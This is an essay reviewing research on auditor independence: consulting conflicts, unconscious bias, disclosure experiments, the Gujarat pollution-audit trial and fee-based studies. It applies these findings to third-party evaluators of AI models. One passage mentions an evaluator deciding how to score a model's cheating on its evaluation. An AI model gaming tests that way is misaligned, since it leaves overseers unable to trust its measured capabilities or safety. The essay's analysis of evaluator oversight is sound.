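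Chan and Liu assume that an auditor has no professional pride and no interest in whether the company is sound. Such an auditor makes almost no effort if damages are close to zero and the cap is tight enough to keep it honest. But many people who test AI models for danger do so because they worry about it, and METR looks hard for problems without charging a fee. However, Chan and Liu also leave out the possibility that consulting helps auditors find problems, which would count against a ban.

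Consulting could also affect audits through competition. In *How Is the Audit Market Affected by Characteristics of the Nonaudit Services Market?*, Friedman and Mahieux show that competing in both the audit and consulting markets can change how much a firm invests in audit quality, even when consulting doesn't give the firm knowledge it can use in audits or make it less independent.

### Bias that the auditor doesn't notice

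According to Moore and colleagues, economists such as DeAngelo and Simunic assumed that an auditor chooses between auditing honestly and colluding with the client's managers. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore challenged this assumption in "Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits", a 2002 article in *Harvard Business Review*. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that they considered corrupt accountants a smaller danger than unconscious bias in accountants who intend to do things right.

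*Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest* (Moore and Loewenstein, 2004) argues that self-interest works automatically and often unconsciously, whereas working out what one owes to other people usually takes deliberate thought. An auditor may therefore start to favor the client before considering their duty to investors.

Moore and colleagues call the gradual result "moral seduction". People with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and examine contrary evidence more critically. This can affect their judgment most when the evidence is ambiguous. For example, when METR had to decide how to score GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, a biased evaluator could have chosen the convenient answer and honestly believed it was right.

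People are also more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. Auditors mostly approve accounts that managers have prepared. An evaluator that reviews a developer's risk report is in a similar position, so it may be more vulnerable to this bias than one that runs its own tests.

Small concessions can also build up into deliberate fraud, even though the auditor may have had no dishonest intention at first. Moore and colleagues imagine an auditor who lets a borderline accounting practice pass. A year later the client goes a little further, and the auditor overlooks it because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth year, the auditor and client are covering up the violation together.

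Heavier penalties do little to prevent the early stages of this process. An auditor who sincerely believes the accounts are fair sees almost no chance of being exposed as dishonest, so doubling the penalty adds barely any deterrence. The penalty is also uncertain and may be years away, while an angry client is an immediate problem. According to a summary by James Martin, an accounting professor, the 2002 article said that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would not solve the problem and might even make it worse.

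Penalties could still help indirectly, because a firm that fears lawsuits has reason to set up internal reviewers who can catch its auditors' mistakes, whether or not bias caused them. Moore and colleagues accept that this incentive exists but doubt it is strong enough. Andersen's internal reviewers, the Professional Standards Group, made recommendations on Enron that the firm's leaders overruled.

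If the bias is unconscious, it will also leave little evidence. At the SEC's hearings in 2000, the accounting industry argued that nobody could point to a single audit that consulting had tainted. Moore and colleagues reply that this is like asking for proof that smoking caused a particular person's lung cancer. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute with individual cases, so the evidence has to come from experiments or large samples. The experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* suggest that people with a conflict of interest believe their own biased assessments.

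Auditors do deliver very unwelcome news to clients who pay them. In Reynolds and Francis's sample of 2,439 companies in possible financial trouble, auditors gave 224 a going-concern opinion, a formal warning that the company might not survive the next year. Bias may have kept that number too low, but it didn't prevent such warnings altogether. Some versions of the psychological argument therefore go too far, such as the claim in *The impossibility of auditor independence*, by Bazerman and two colleagues, that psychological independence is impossible when the company's managers hire and pay the auditor.

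Researchers also disagree about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Nelson, another accounting researcher, wanted to trust the profession and collect more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform. Who is right depends partly on how much useful knowledge a ban would destroy, and the psychological theory is of little help in estimating that.

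### What the theories predict

The three accounts differ most clearly in what they predict would happen if somebody changed the evaluator's circumstances:

| Change | Calculated self-interest | Knowledge spillover | Unconscious bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| One client buys much more advice | Less reporting, once the profit at stake exceeds the expected cost of exposure | More problems found | Judgments drift toward the client |
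| Penalties for dishonesty rise | More reporting | Little change | Little change, unless firms add independent reviewers |
| The evaluator gains many other clients | More reporting | Little change | Little change for staff whose careers depend on one client |
| The evidence becomes clearer | More reporting, if clear evidence makes exposure likelier | Advisory knowledge matters less | Less bias |
| Advisory and evaluation staff stop working together | Little change, if the organization earns the same profit | Fewer problems found | Less bias, if evaluators feel less attached to the client |

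Fee data cannot easily separate these explanations. If companies that buy a lot of consulting have audits about as good as other companies' audits, consulting may have no effect, or better detection and weaker reporting may roughly cancel out, as they do in the example of 0.45 and 0.42. Experimenters can separate the explanations by giving all participants the same evidence and changing only whom they work for or how they are paid.

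## Experiments on conflicted auditors

Experimenters usually know what evidence an auditor saw, so they have a better chance of telling a biased report from an honest mistake. They can also assign conflicts of interest at random, so that the results can't be explained by, say, companies with something to hide buying more consulting. But most of these experiments are small and artificial, and only one of those below set out to test whether selling consulting makes audits worse.

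### Auditors who also sell consulting

*The Impact of Consulting Services on Audit Quality* (Kowaleski, Mayhew and Tegeler, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants traded in small laboratory markets. Some played managers, who produced assets, sold them to buyers and hired auditors to verify their reports of the assets' value. In one version of the market, the auditors only audited. In a second, they also consulted for the managers they audited, and in a third, they consulted only for managers they did not audit.

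The third version, in which the client buys only audits, is relevant because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act pushed the consulting business of the four largest accounting firms toward companies they don't audit, and that business kept growing. Kowaleski and colleagues put it at 41% of the firms' US revenue, against 34% for auditing. Members of the PCAOB, the US board that inspects auditors, worried that a firm full of consultants would get used to pleasing clients and carry the habit into its audits, even when it had no consulting income to lose from the client being audited. An AI evaluator that sold monitoring software only to banks could have the same problem.

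In their planned analysis, Kowaleski and colleagues found no difference in audit quality between the three versions of the experiment, though quality varied more when auditors also did consulting. In further analysis, consulting seemed to make auditors cooperate more with managers. Audits got better if the manager preferred a good audit and worse if the manager preferred a bad one.

The journal reviewed and accepted the design and planned analysis before the experiment, so the researchers could not choose whichever test gave the most interesting answer. This makes the finding of no difference more credible than most. The result about cooperation lacks that protection because it came from unplanned analyses, and it should be tested separately. If it is right, a developer that sincerely wants to know whether its model is dangerous would get a better evaluation from an evaluator that also advises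 it. But the public most needs outside evaluators for developers that would rather not know.

Kowaleski and colleagues were looking for a habit of cooperation and not for knowledge spillovers, so their experiment says little about those.

### People who take a side

If bias is unconscious, people should stay biased even when they have a reason to be accurate and are trying to be. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, by Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman, reports three experiments on this.

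The first experiment used 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, with an average of five years' experience, though nine later withdrew their answers. The auditors read five invented cases in which US accounting rules gave no clear answer, such as whether a company should count some revenue now or later. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. The auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The difference was slightly more than a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely results are spread.

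The gap is modest, but the auditors had only read a sentence or so about whom they worked for, and had no real client or fee at stake. They also had unusual reasons to be careful, as they had recently come from Arthur Andersen after its conviction, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". However, their own estimates of the right figures did not differ significantly between the two groups.

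The researchers also varied whether auditors judged the company's figures before or after working out their own answer. The order made no significant difference. This is weak evidence against the idea that evaluators would better resist a developer's conclusions if they wrote down their own first.

The second experiment put 112 paid volunteers in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company that was for sale. The agents first advised their clients on the price. Then each agent gave the experimenters a valuation that neither client would see, and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the figure set by a panel of accounting and finance professors. The professors had valued the company at $14 million, while on average the sellers' agents put it at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

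The agents knew that their role had affected their valuations, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $0.13 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. In the third experiment, with another 112 volunteers, 57% of the agents bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were right.

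Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman expected money to make the bias worse. In the second experiment, some agents got a flat fee of $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some could receive up to $10 of future business if their client was pleased with them. The type of pay did not significantly affect their private valuations. In the third experiment, every agent got the flat fee, but some never met their clients while others chatted with them for a few minutes about their home towns and hobbies. Meeting the client had no significant effect either, though sellers' agents again gave much higher values than buyers' agents ($16.5 million against $11.3 million).

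These last two results are weaker than they look because each experiment split only 56 agents into three groups, too few to reliably detect anything but a large effect. Agents who never met their clients were off by $1.4 million in the client's favor, and the others by $3.5 million. That difference would be important if real, but the experiment was too small to show whether it was.

Another problem is that the agents had a partisan job before anyone asked them to be neutral, whereas nobody tells an auditor to argue for the client. The experiment more closely matches an evaluator that sells advice, whose staff might help a lab defend its safety measures and later judge them. It suggests that a flat fee would not make those staff impartial, and that somebody else should do the judging. But $3 is a very small reward for accuracy, and a professional with a reputation to protect might try harder.

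### Changing who hires the auditor

Auditors who fear losing a client should become more honest if the client's managers can no longer fire them. Mayhew and Pike (2004) tested this in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, using laboratory markets where they could directly measure violations of independence. Violations fell when investors, rather than managers, hired and fired the auditor.

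It is less clear how well the result applies to real companies. Investors in an experiment can easily choose an auditor, which would be hard for the thousands of shareholders in a large company. Managers in an experiment may also have more power than real ones, since the board's audit committee formally hires the auditor in listed companies.

*Auditor Hiring Control* (2023) found that highly experienced auditors saw management as more powerful when it controlled the hiring of auditors. Surprisingly, the auditors who saw management as more powerful were more willing to challenge it, perhaps because an obvious threat puts professionals on their guard. The experiment assigned control over hiring, but not how powerful each auditor thought management was, so something else could explain why those auditors were more willing to challenge it. The result is still a reason not to assume that experienced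 auditors will give in whenever a client can fire them.

### Disclosing the conflict

AI evaluators mostly deal with conflicts of interest by disclosing them, which is cheap. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can leave people worse informed, although one would expect them to benefit from knowing to trust a conflicted source a bit less.

Cain describes the experiment in his doctoral dissertation. The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some of them, the estimators, had to guess the value of the coins in six jars, and earned more for accurate guesses. The others were advisers, who could examine the jars closely and then suggest a value. There were three versions:

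- Advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and the estimator knew it.
- Advisers earned more when the estimator guessed high, and the estimator did not know.
- Advisers earned more when the estimator guessed high, and the estimator knew.

In one experiment, advisers who were paid for getting estimators to guess high exaggerated more when the estimators knew about the conflict of interest. The estimators discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

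Cain and his coauthors give two reasons why advisers might behave like this. One is strategic, because an adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice will exaggerate to compensate. The other is moral, because an adviser whose listener has been warned feels that exaggerating is fair and no longer feels guilty about misleading them.

Listeners have trouble because a number influences them even when they distrust it. In another experiment in Cain's dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States (then 281 million) after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. Others read that it was random, and others got only a vague warning. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the type of warning made no significant difference.

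Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure can reduce bias as well as increase it. Disclosure seems to remind advisers of their profession's norms. They become more careful if the norm is to put clients first, but exaggerate more if it is to look after oneself. Sah also repeated the main experiment from Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, in which advisers recommended house prices to less-informed people. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose. There was little or no sign that disclosure changed how listeners used the advice, but the combined results of the two experiments showed that it left listeners with less money.

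The effect on advisers has replicated in at least one direct test, but it depends on the setting. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the experiments in which disclosure works best make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, and that bias in medicine is usually harder to see. Cain is defending his own earlier result, but the point seems fair and probably applies to AI evaluation too. A reader who learns that the developer paid for an evaluation may still not know how much to adjust its conclusion.

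The coin-jar experiment was unrealistic in a way that favors Cain's conclusion. The students were anonymous to each other, so an adviser had little reputation to lose. An AI evaluator has more to lose because it publishes under its own name and other experts may later test the same model.

Disclosure can also harm honest advisers. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, ran six experiments with 1,766 people in which advisers gave good advice but had to disclose a conflict of interest. The disclosure damaged their relationship with the people they advised. *Independence in Appearance and in Fact* (2004) found a similar problem in laboratory markets modeled on the US rule about disclosing auditors' fees. The disclosed fees could mislead investors when an auditor looked compromised but wasn't, or looked independent but was compromised.

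According to *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018), people may feel more pressure to follow an adviser who has just admitted to a conflict, even when they trust the advice less, because refusing would look like an accusation. This pressure is presumably weaker for somebody reading a published report than for a patient facing a doctor or an official who meets the same evaluator every month.

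Outside the laboratory, most of the evidence comes from doctors who take money from drug companies, and it is also mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) reviews some of it. A disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drugs, both generic and branded. A 2012 federal law had little effect on the average payment, but companies then paid more money to fewer doctors. In states that had to post payments publicly, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. Publicity may deter people with small conflicts but do little about large ones.

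### The Gujarat trial

The best field evidence comes from a study of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that randomly assigned factories to a different auditing system.

Under the old system, which a court had set up in 1996, each factory hired and paid a private auditor to measure its pollution three times a year. An auditor could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke the license of any auditor who filed false reports. But a factory could buy a report for as little as $200 or $300, less than it usually cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were evidently not taking them.

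The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. About half stayed with the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool at a fixed rate of about $900 per factory, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Factories under the old system reported paying about $480.
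3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-measurements. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Late in the second year, the engineers secretly re-measured some of the factories that were under the old system as well. For particulates, a kind of air pollution, auditors had reported 7% of readings as over the legal limit, while the engineers found 59%. The auditors' figures also clustered just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings were false passes, which the auditors reported as within the limit but the engineers found to be over it.

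The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Differences between the auditors don't fully explain the drop, because firms that worked under both systems at once passed fewer readings under the new one. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured actual pollution and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the factories under the new system. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished factories. It threatened to close or cut off fewer than 10% of those just over the limit, but more than 70% of those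 at over ten times the limit, so only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest audit. The 0.21 estimate depends quite heavily on a few extreme readings. Capping the top 1% reduces it to 0.11, though the researchers give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

The trial can't fully separate the effects of the four changes, because every factory in the new system got all four. The researchers had too few factories to test each change separately. They also thought that some changes would fail alone. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money and go on making up numbers. If somebody checked their work but factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win auditors business.

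The pay for accuracy began a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. During the first year, auditors under the new system reported gradually less pollution, probably because the factories were getting cleaner. When the new pay began at the start of the second year, the pollution they reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no such jump under the old system. This suggests that the pay made auditors more accurate, but something else could have changed at the same time. Re-measurement may also have helped by itself, though the evidence is weaker. Auditors under the old system became more accurate after the engineers had visited one of their factories.

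Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman found that a reward for accuracy did not remove bias, whereas in Gujarat it seems to have helped. The two results are compatible because an auditor who has been inventing readings can fix this by going to the factory and measuring, while an agent who sincerely overvalues a company has no instrument to check the valuation against. AI evaluators do both kinds of work. A second team could rerun a test of whether a model can write malware, provided the developer gave it the same access, but it would be much harder to check a judgment about whether a risk report's argument is convincing.

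The trial tested who chooses and pays the auditor, not the effect of consulting. The auditors did recommend ways to control pollution, but as part of the audit itself. The trial is therefore strong evidence that having the audited firm pay the auditor can corrupt an inspection, and that a different arrangement can largely repair it, but it doesn't show how much worse a consulting contract would make things. It also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues point out that over a longer period the people re-measuring pollution might start colluding with the auditors.

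In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental auditors. The rules require random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines. They also forbid auditors to audit their own work, including any environmental plan they prepared for the factory. The Gujarat trial did not test this safeguard.

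## Studies of consulting fees and audit results

Researchers use the auditor fees that American companies have had to disclose since 2001 to check whether companies that buy a lot of non-audit services from their auditor have worse accounts than those that buy little. They cannot assign consulting contracts to real companies at random, the way Duflo and colleagues assigned pollution auditors, so they adjust for other differences between companies, such as size, industry and profitability.

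Outsiders can't easily tell which accounts are worse, because they have no list of the problems an auditor could have found. Researchers therefore look for indirect signs: earnings that look manipulated, warnings that auditors failed to give, accounts that companies later had to correct, and investors' reactions. Their results depend a good deal on which sign they choose.

### The first fee disclosures

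Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that paid their auditors higher non-audit fees showed more signs of manipulated earnings. Their paper, *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, became the best-known of these studies.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices* describes a study of disclosures collected from 3,074 nonfinancial companies between February 5, 2001, when the new rule took effect, and June 15. More than 95% of the companies bought non-audit services from their auditors, whereas the SEC had relied on data suggesting that only about a quarter of audit clients did. These services made up about half of what the average company paid its auditor.

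One test used analysts' forecasts. If analysts expect a company to earn $1.00 a share and it is on track to earn 99 cents, its managers have a strong reason to add a penny, for instance by booking a sale a few days early. A single company matching its forecast exactly proves nothing, but if companies that buy a lot of consulting from their auditors match their forecasts unusually often and rarely miss by a penny, the auditors may be letting them adjust the figures. Pollution readings in Gujarat similarly bunched just under the legal limit.

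Frankel and colleagues found that companies with high non-audit fees were less likely to fall just short of the forecast and more likely to meet it or beat it by one cent. A typical company's chance of meeting or just beating the forecast would rise by 8% if its non-audit fees, as a share of total fees, went from the lowest quarter of the sample to the highest.

They found no link between consulting fees and another common target, a small rise in earnings over the previous year. Nelson attributed this to investors at the time caring mostly about forecasts. She may well be right, but she offered this explanation after seeing the result, and the lack of a link should count a little against the idea that consulting makes auditors lenient in general.

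Unlike companies that paid more for consulting, companies that paid more for the audit itself showed fewer signs of manipulation, perhaps because a larger fee buys more work. Nelson accepted that auditors might learn useful things about a client from consulting, but she thought that, on average, the extra reason to please the client outweighed this benefit.

### How researchers estimate manipulation

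Frankel and colleagues also looked at discretionary accruals, and most of the later dispute is about these.

Accruals are the difference between a company's earnings and the cash from its operations. If the company delivers goods in December and the customer pays in February, the sale counts toward earnings in the year of delivery, even though the cash arrives the next year. Most accruals are routine, but some, called discretionary accruals, depend on managers' judgment, such as an estimate of how many customers will never pay. Managers can easily use these to move profit from one year to another.

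Nobody publishes discretionary accruals, so researchers have to estimate them. The usual method, the Jones model, predicts what a company's accruals ought to be and treats whatever is left over as discretionary. Koh, Rajgopal and Srinivasan (2013), in *Non-Audit Services and Financial Reporting Quality*, use a common version of it:

accruals ÷ A = a × (1 ÷ A) + b × (S − R) ÷ A + c × P ÷ A + discretionary accruals

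Here A is the company's total assets at the start of the year, S is the growth in its sales, R is the growth in what customers owe it, and P is its property, plant and equipment. Researchers find a, b and c by fitting the equation to many companies, usually from the same industry.

Suppose a company has assets of $100 million, earnings of $12 million and operating cash flow of $5 million. Its accruals are $7 million, or 7% of assets. If the model predicts 3%, the company's discretionary accruals are 4% of assets.

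Most of the studies then ignore the sign, so that −4% counts the same as +4%, because managers sometimes want to report too little profit. A company may exaggerate its losses in a bad year, creating what accountants call a cookie jar reserve, and quietly reverse the entry later. Frankel and colleagues found larger unsigned discretionary accruals at companies that paid higher non-audit fees.

The method's weakness is that the leftover includes everything the model fails to predict, so an honest company with an unusual business will also have a large leftover.

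### The dispute over company performance

In *Do nonaudit services compromise auditor independence?*, Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) repeated the analysis on 3,170 companies and argued that Frankel and colleagues had mistaken the effects of company performance for earnings manipulation.

A company that is doing unusually well often has unusual accruals for innocent reasons. For example, it may be filling its warehouses to keep up with orders, and its new customers may not have paid yet. It might also buy a lot of consulting because it is growing. Consulting fees and accruals would then rise together even if every auditor behaved perfectly.

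A researcher can adjust for this in four steps:

1. Estimate every company's discretionary accruals with the model.
2. For each company, find others in its industry with a similar return on assets (profit divided by assets).
3. Work out the typical discretionary accruals of those others.
4. Subtract that figure from the company's own.

If the company in the example has discretionary accruals of 4% of assets and similarly profitable companies typically have 3.5%, only the difference, 0.5% of assets, is treated as possible manipulation. The researcher then checks whether this difference rises with non-audit fees.

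When Ashbaugh and colleagues adjusted for performance, their results on accruals no longer matched those of Frankel and colleagues. They also found no statistically significant link between fees and whether companies met analysts' forecasts, and concluded that no systematic evidence showed auditors giving up their independence.

Although the adjustment seems sensible, it also removes some real manipulation from the estimate. A company that inflates its profit also inflates its return on assets, so the researcher will compare it with companies that are really more profitable or that inflate their profits too. Finding no link after the adjustment therefore weakens the original result but doesn't show that the auditors did nothing wrong.

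The forecast result was also fragile. Larcker and Richardson (2003), in *Fees Paid to Audit Firms, Accrual Choices and Corporate Governance*, report that Francis and Ke found it depended heavily on which companies were compared. This is plausible, since companies that just meet a forecast could be compared with those that just miss it or with all others.

### Measuring dependence on a client

Another objection was to Frankel and colleagues' main measure, the fee ratio, which is non-audit fees divided by total fees. As Larcker and Richardson point out, a client that pays one dollar for auditing and one for consulting has the same ratio as a client that pays ten million for each. The ratio therefore doesn't show how much the auditor would lose if the client left, which is what matters in DeAngelo's theory.

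In *Client Importance, Nonaudit Services, and Abnormal Accruals*, Chung and Kallapur (2003) divided each client's total fees, and separately its non-audit fees, by the audit firm's US revenue or by an estimate of the local office's revenue. Among 1,871 clients of the Big Five, they found no statistically significant link between these ratios and discretionary accruals.

The ratio still has some merit. Koh and colleagues explain why consulting money might give a client more power over its auditor than the same amount in audit fees. A company that dismisses its auditor during an argument about its accounts will alarm investors, but few people will notice if it moves its consulting work to another firm, which can do the work just as well. The client can therefore punish the auditor with almost no harm to itself. If this is right, researchers who count all fees alike may miss the greater risk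 from consulting fees.

Larcker and Richardson applied both kinds of measure to 5,103 company-years (one company's accounts for one year) from 2000 and 2001. They used a statistical method that sorts companies into groups and allows the relationship between fees and accruals to differ between groups, rather than assuming it is the same for every company.

Using the fee ratio, Larcker and Richardson found the same positive link as Frankel and colleagues, but only in a group making up about 8.5% of the sample, or roughly 430 company-years. These companies were smaller than the rest. Their managers and other insiders held more of the shares, and institutions such as pension funds held fewer. Larcker and Richardson took this as a sign of weak governance, meaning that few people were in a position to challenge the managers.

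The link reversed with measures based on how much a client paid. Auditors allowed smaller unusual accruals at clients that paid them more, most clearly at companies with weak governance. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Do Accountants Who Act as Consultants Take Greater Care or Cut Corners?*, Richardson explained that the collapse of a big client would devastate an auditor's reputation.

The two findings are harder to reconcile than they first appear because they concern similar companies. Small companies with powerful insiders seem to get worse audits as consulting's share of the fees rises, but better audits as total fees rise. Both could be true if auditors are more careful when total fees are high but more willing to go along with the client when most of the fees are for consulting. The two measures may also reflect different features of the companies and reveal little about auditors.

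Ernst & Young, one of the firms whose conduct was in question, helped fund this research. The funding is relevant in a literature about conflicts of interest, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

### Consulting in the 1970s

The fees published in 2001 came from an unusual period, when a stock market boom was ending and the SEC was watching auditors closely. Koh and colleagues found earlier figures. In 1978 the SEC had required companies to disclose what they paid their auditors for non-audit services as a percentage of the audit fee. It withdrew the rule in 1982, after a change of chairman and a turn toward deregulation.

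One might have expected consulting to do a lot of damage in these years. The government had recently pressed the accountants' professional body to drop its rules against competitive bidding, and audit fees were falling. Consultants and auditors also worked more closely than they did later, and audit partners typically controlled the budgets and promotions of both. In 1979 Harvey Kapnick, the head of Arthur Andersen, proposed splitting the firm into separate auditing and consulting businesses because he expected the SEC to demand it. The proposal caused such a row that he retired early, within weeks.

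Koh and colleagues copied the percentages by hand from the filings of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and collected 1,281 company-years of data for 1978 to 1980. Non-audit services made up 17.5% of total fees on average. About a quarter of the companies reported paying for information systems work, which could include work on the accounting systems the auditor would later rely on.

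Buying more consulting was associated with better financial reporting. Companies that bought more non-audit services were less likely to report a suspiciously small rise in annual earnings, and those that bought more systems work also had smaller discretionary accruals. Koh and colleagues concluded that the findings fit knowledge spillovers. When companies stopped disclosing the fees, their financial reporting did not get worse, even at companies that had previously reported high fees.

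The evidence is weaker than this sounds. Koh and colleagues counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one that strong less than one time in ten. Five of their six main tests favored consulting by this standard, but only one, on systems work and small earnings increases, met the more usual standard of one in twenty. They also acknowledge that companies that care about good accounts may be the ones that hire their auditor to improve their systems. Since consulting was only 17.5% of fees, the study can't show what happens when it makes up half.

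### Warnings that auditors gave

Managers prepare the accounts, so signs of manipulation are at best indirect evidence about the auditor. A going-concern opinion is the auditor's own decision, and clients hate this warning because it can make raising money much harder.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied going-concern warnings in about a thousand financially distressed companies, using fees for the year 2000. If consulting made auditors reluctant to issue warnings, distressed clients that bought a lot of it should have received fewer. DeFond and colleagues found no significant link between the warnings and non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees. The result held for unexpected fees, the part that a company's size and other features do not predict.

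*Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies*, a study of struggling manufacturers, also found no link between non-audit fees and warnings. Companies that paid higher audit fees were more likely to get a warning, the opposite of what one would expect if companies were paying auditors not to warn. An auditor that doubts a client's survival probably does more work and bills for it, so the doubts may explain both the higher fee and the warning.

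In Australia, by contrast, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that auditors with higher non-audit fees were less likely to issue a going-concern opinion to distressed clients. Fewer warnings do not always mean worse audits, because many companies that receive one survive, and an auditor who knows a client well may be better at avoiding false alarms. Researchers can distinguish good judgment from timidity only by tracking which companies later fail.

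Other studies look more broadly at all the ways an auditor can qualify its opinion, such as objecting to a particular figure. *The impact of auditor-provided non-audit services on audit quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023) lists 14 of these studies, from Australia, Britain, Malaysia and elsewhere. Six found fewer qualified opinions where non-audit fees were higher, six found no significant difference, and one found slightly more. The last, from Spain, found that the result varied by type of service.

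Six out of 14 is more than one would expect by chance if consulting had no effect. But Quick and colleagues caution that a clean opinion is a bad sign only if something is wrong with the accounts, and most companies in such samples may have had sound accounts. They also note that consultants may fix a problem before the audit starts, in which case the auditor is right not to object.

### Accounts that companies later corrected

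A restatement is a company's later correction of accounts that its auditor had approved. It is more concrete than an estimate of accruals because it shows that the published figures were wrong. A restatement is sometimes to an auditor's credit, though, because a determined auditor may have forced the company to make it, as Larcker and Richardson point out.

Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, compared companies that restated their accounts with similar companies that did not. They used private fee data from 1995 to 2000, before the disclosure rule, that was detailed enough to separate the services, which most studies of the 2001 figures could not do well. The table shows their results alongside those of Koh and colleagues for the 1970s.

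| Service bought from the auditor | Restatements, 1995–2000 (Kinney and colleagues) | Signs of manipulation, 1978–1980 (Koh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Fewer | No link |
| Information systems | No significant link | Fewer |
| Internal audit | No significant link | – |
| Unspecified services | Some link with more restatements | – |

Tax work has the best record of the services auditors sell to their clients. Auditors have to check a company's tax expense anyway, and an auditor who prepared the tax returns will know which items are uncertain. Koh and colleagues cite research by Gleason and Mills, who used US tax authority records and found that companies estimated their tax expense more accurately when their auditor also did tax work for them. Government inspection may also help, because an adviser who expects it has less room to be generous to the client. Most consulting has no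 similar outside check.

More surprisingly, neither study found that information systems work did harm, although regulators saw it as a clear case of self-review. However, Koh and colleagues report that only about 5% of listed companies were buying such work from their auditors by the late 1990s, so Kinney and colleagues may have had too few cases to detect a problem.

Unspecified services are the only category with a worrying result, and that result is hard to interpret because the category could include advice on mergers, help with complicated transactions like the Raptors at Enron, or something harmless. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned auditors from doing systems and internal audit work for their audit clients but left most tax work legal. These figures support Congress's decision on tax work, but the case for the two bans has to rest on something other than restatements.

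The significant results came mostly from larger companies, whereas Larcker and Richardson found the harm among small ones. The two studies used different signs of trouble and covered different years, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but together they offer little help in identifying risky clients in advance.

### What investors and lawyers believe

The evidence so far concerns independence in fact. Independence in appearance is easier to study because investors act on their beliefs when they buy and sell shares.

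Frankel and colleagues found that share prices tended to fall slightly on the day a company disclosed high non-audit fees. Ashbaugh and colleagues repeated the test and got different results. A single-day reaction to the fees is hard to measure because companies disclose them in a long document that contains a lot of other news.

Krishnan and colleagues instead measured how share prices responded to earnings announcements. When a company announces higher earnings than investors expected, its share price usually rises, by an amount that depends partly on whether investors believe the figure. The earnings response coefficient is the ratio of the price change to the earnings surprise. In 2001 it was lower for companies with high non-audit fees, which suggests that investors discounted their earnings. When the researchers used unexpected fees as the measure, the discount appeared mainly in the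 second and third quarters after the disclosure. They speculate that investors needed time, and help from the press, to work out which fees were unusually high.

Investors have not always felt this way. In data from 1978 to 1980, share prices responded more strongly to the earnings of companies that bought more consulting from their auditors. Eilifsen, Quick and colleagues (2018) found that investors in Germany also changed their minds, viewing large non-audit fees negatively from 2005 to 2007 but positively from 2010 to 2015. Tax services accounted for the later favorable view.

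Beliefs about auditors have consequences even when they are mistaken. Raghunandan, one of the researchers who studied going-concern opinions, told FIU BizNews that perceptions of non-audit fees can influence how shareholders vote on keeping an auditor. These perceptions also seem to affect which auditors get sued. In *Perceived Auditor Independence and Audit Litigation*, Schmidt (2012) found that restatements companies disclosed between 2001 and 2007 were more likely to lead to a lawsuit over the audit if the auditor had earned higher non-audit fees, whether measured in dollars or as a share of total fees.

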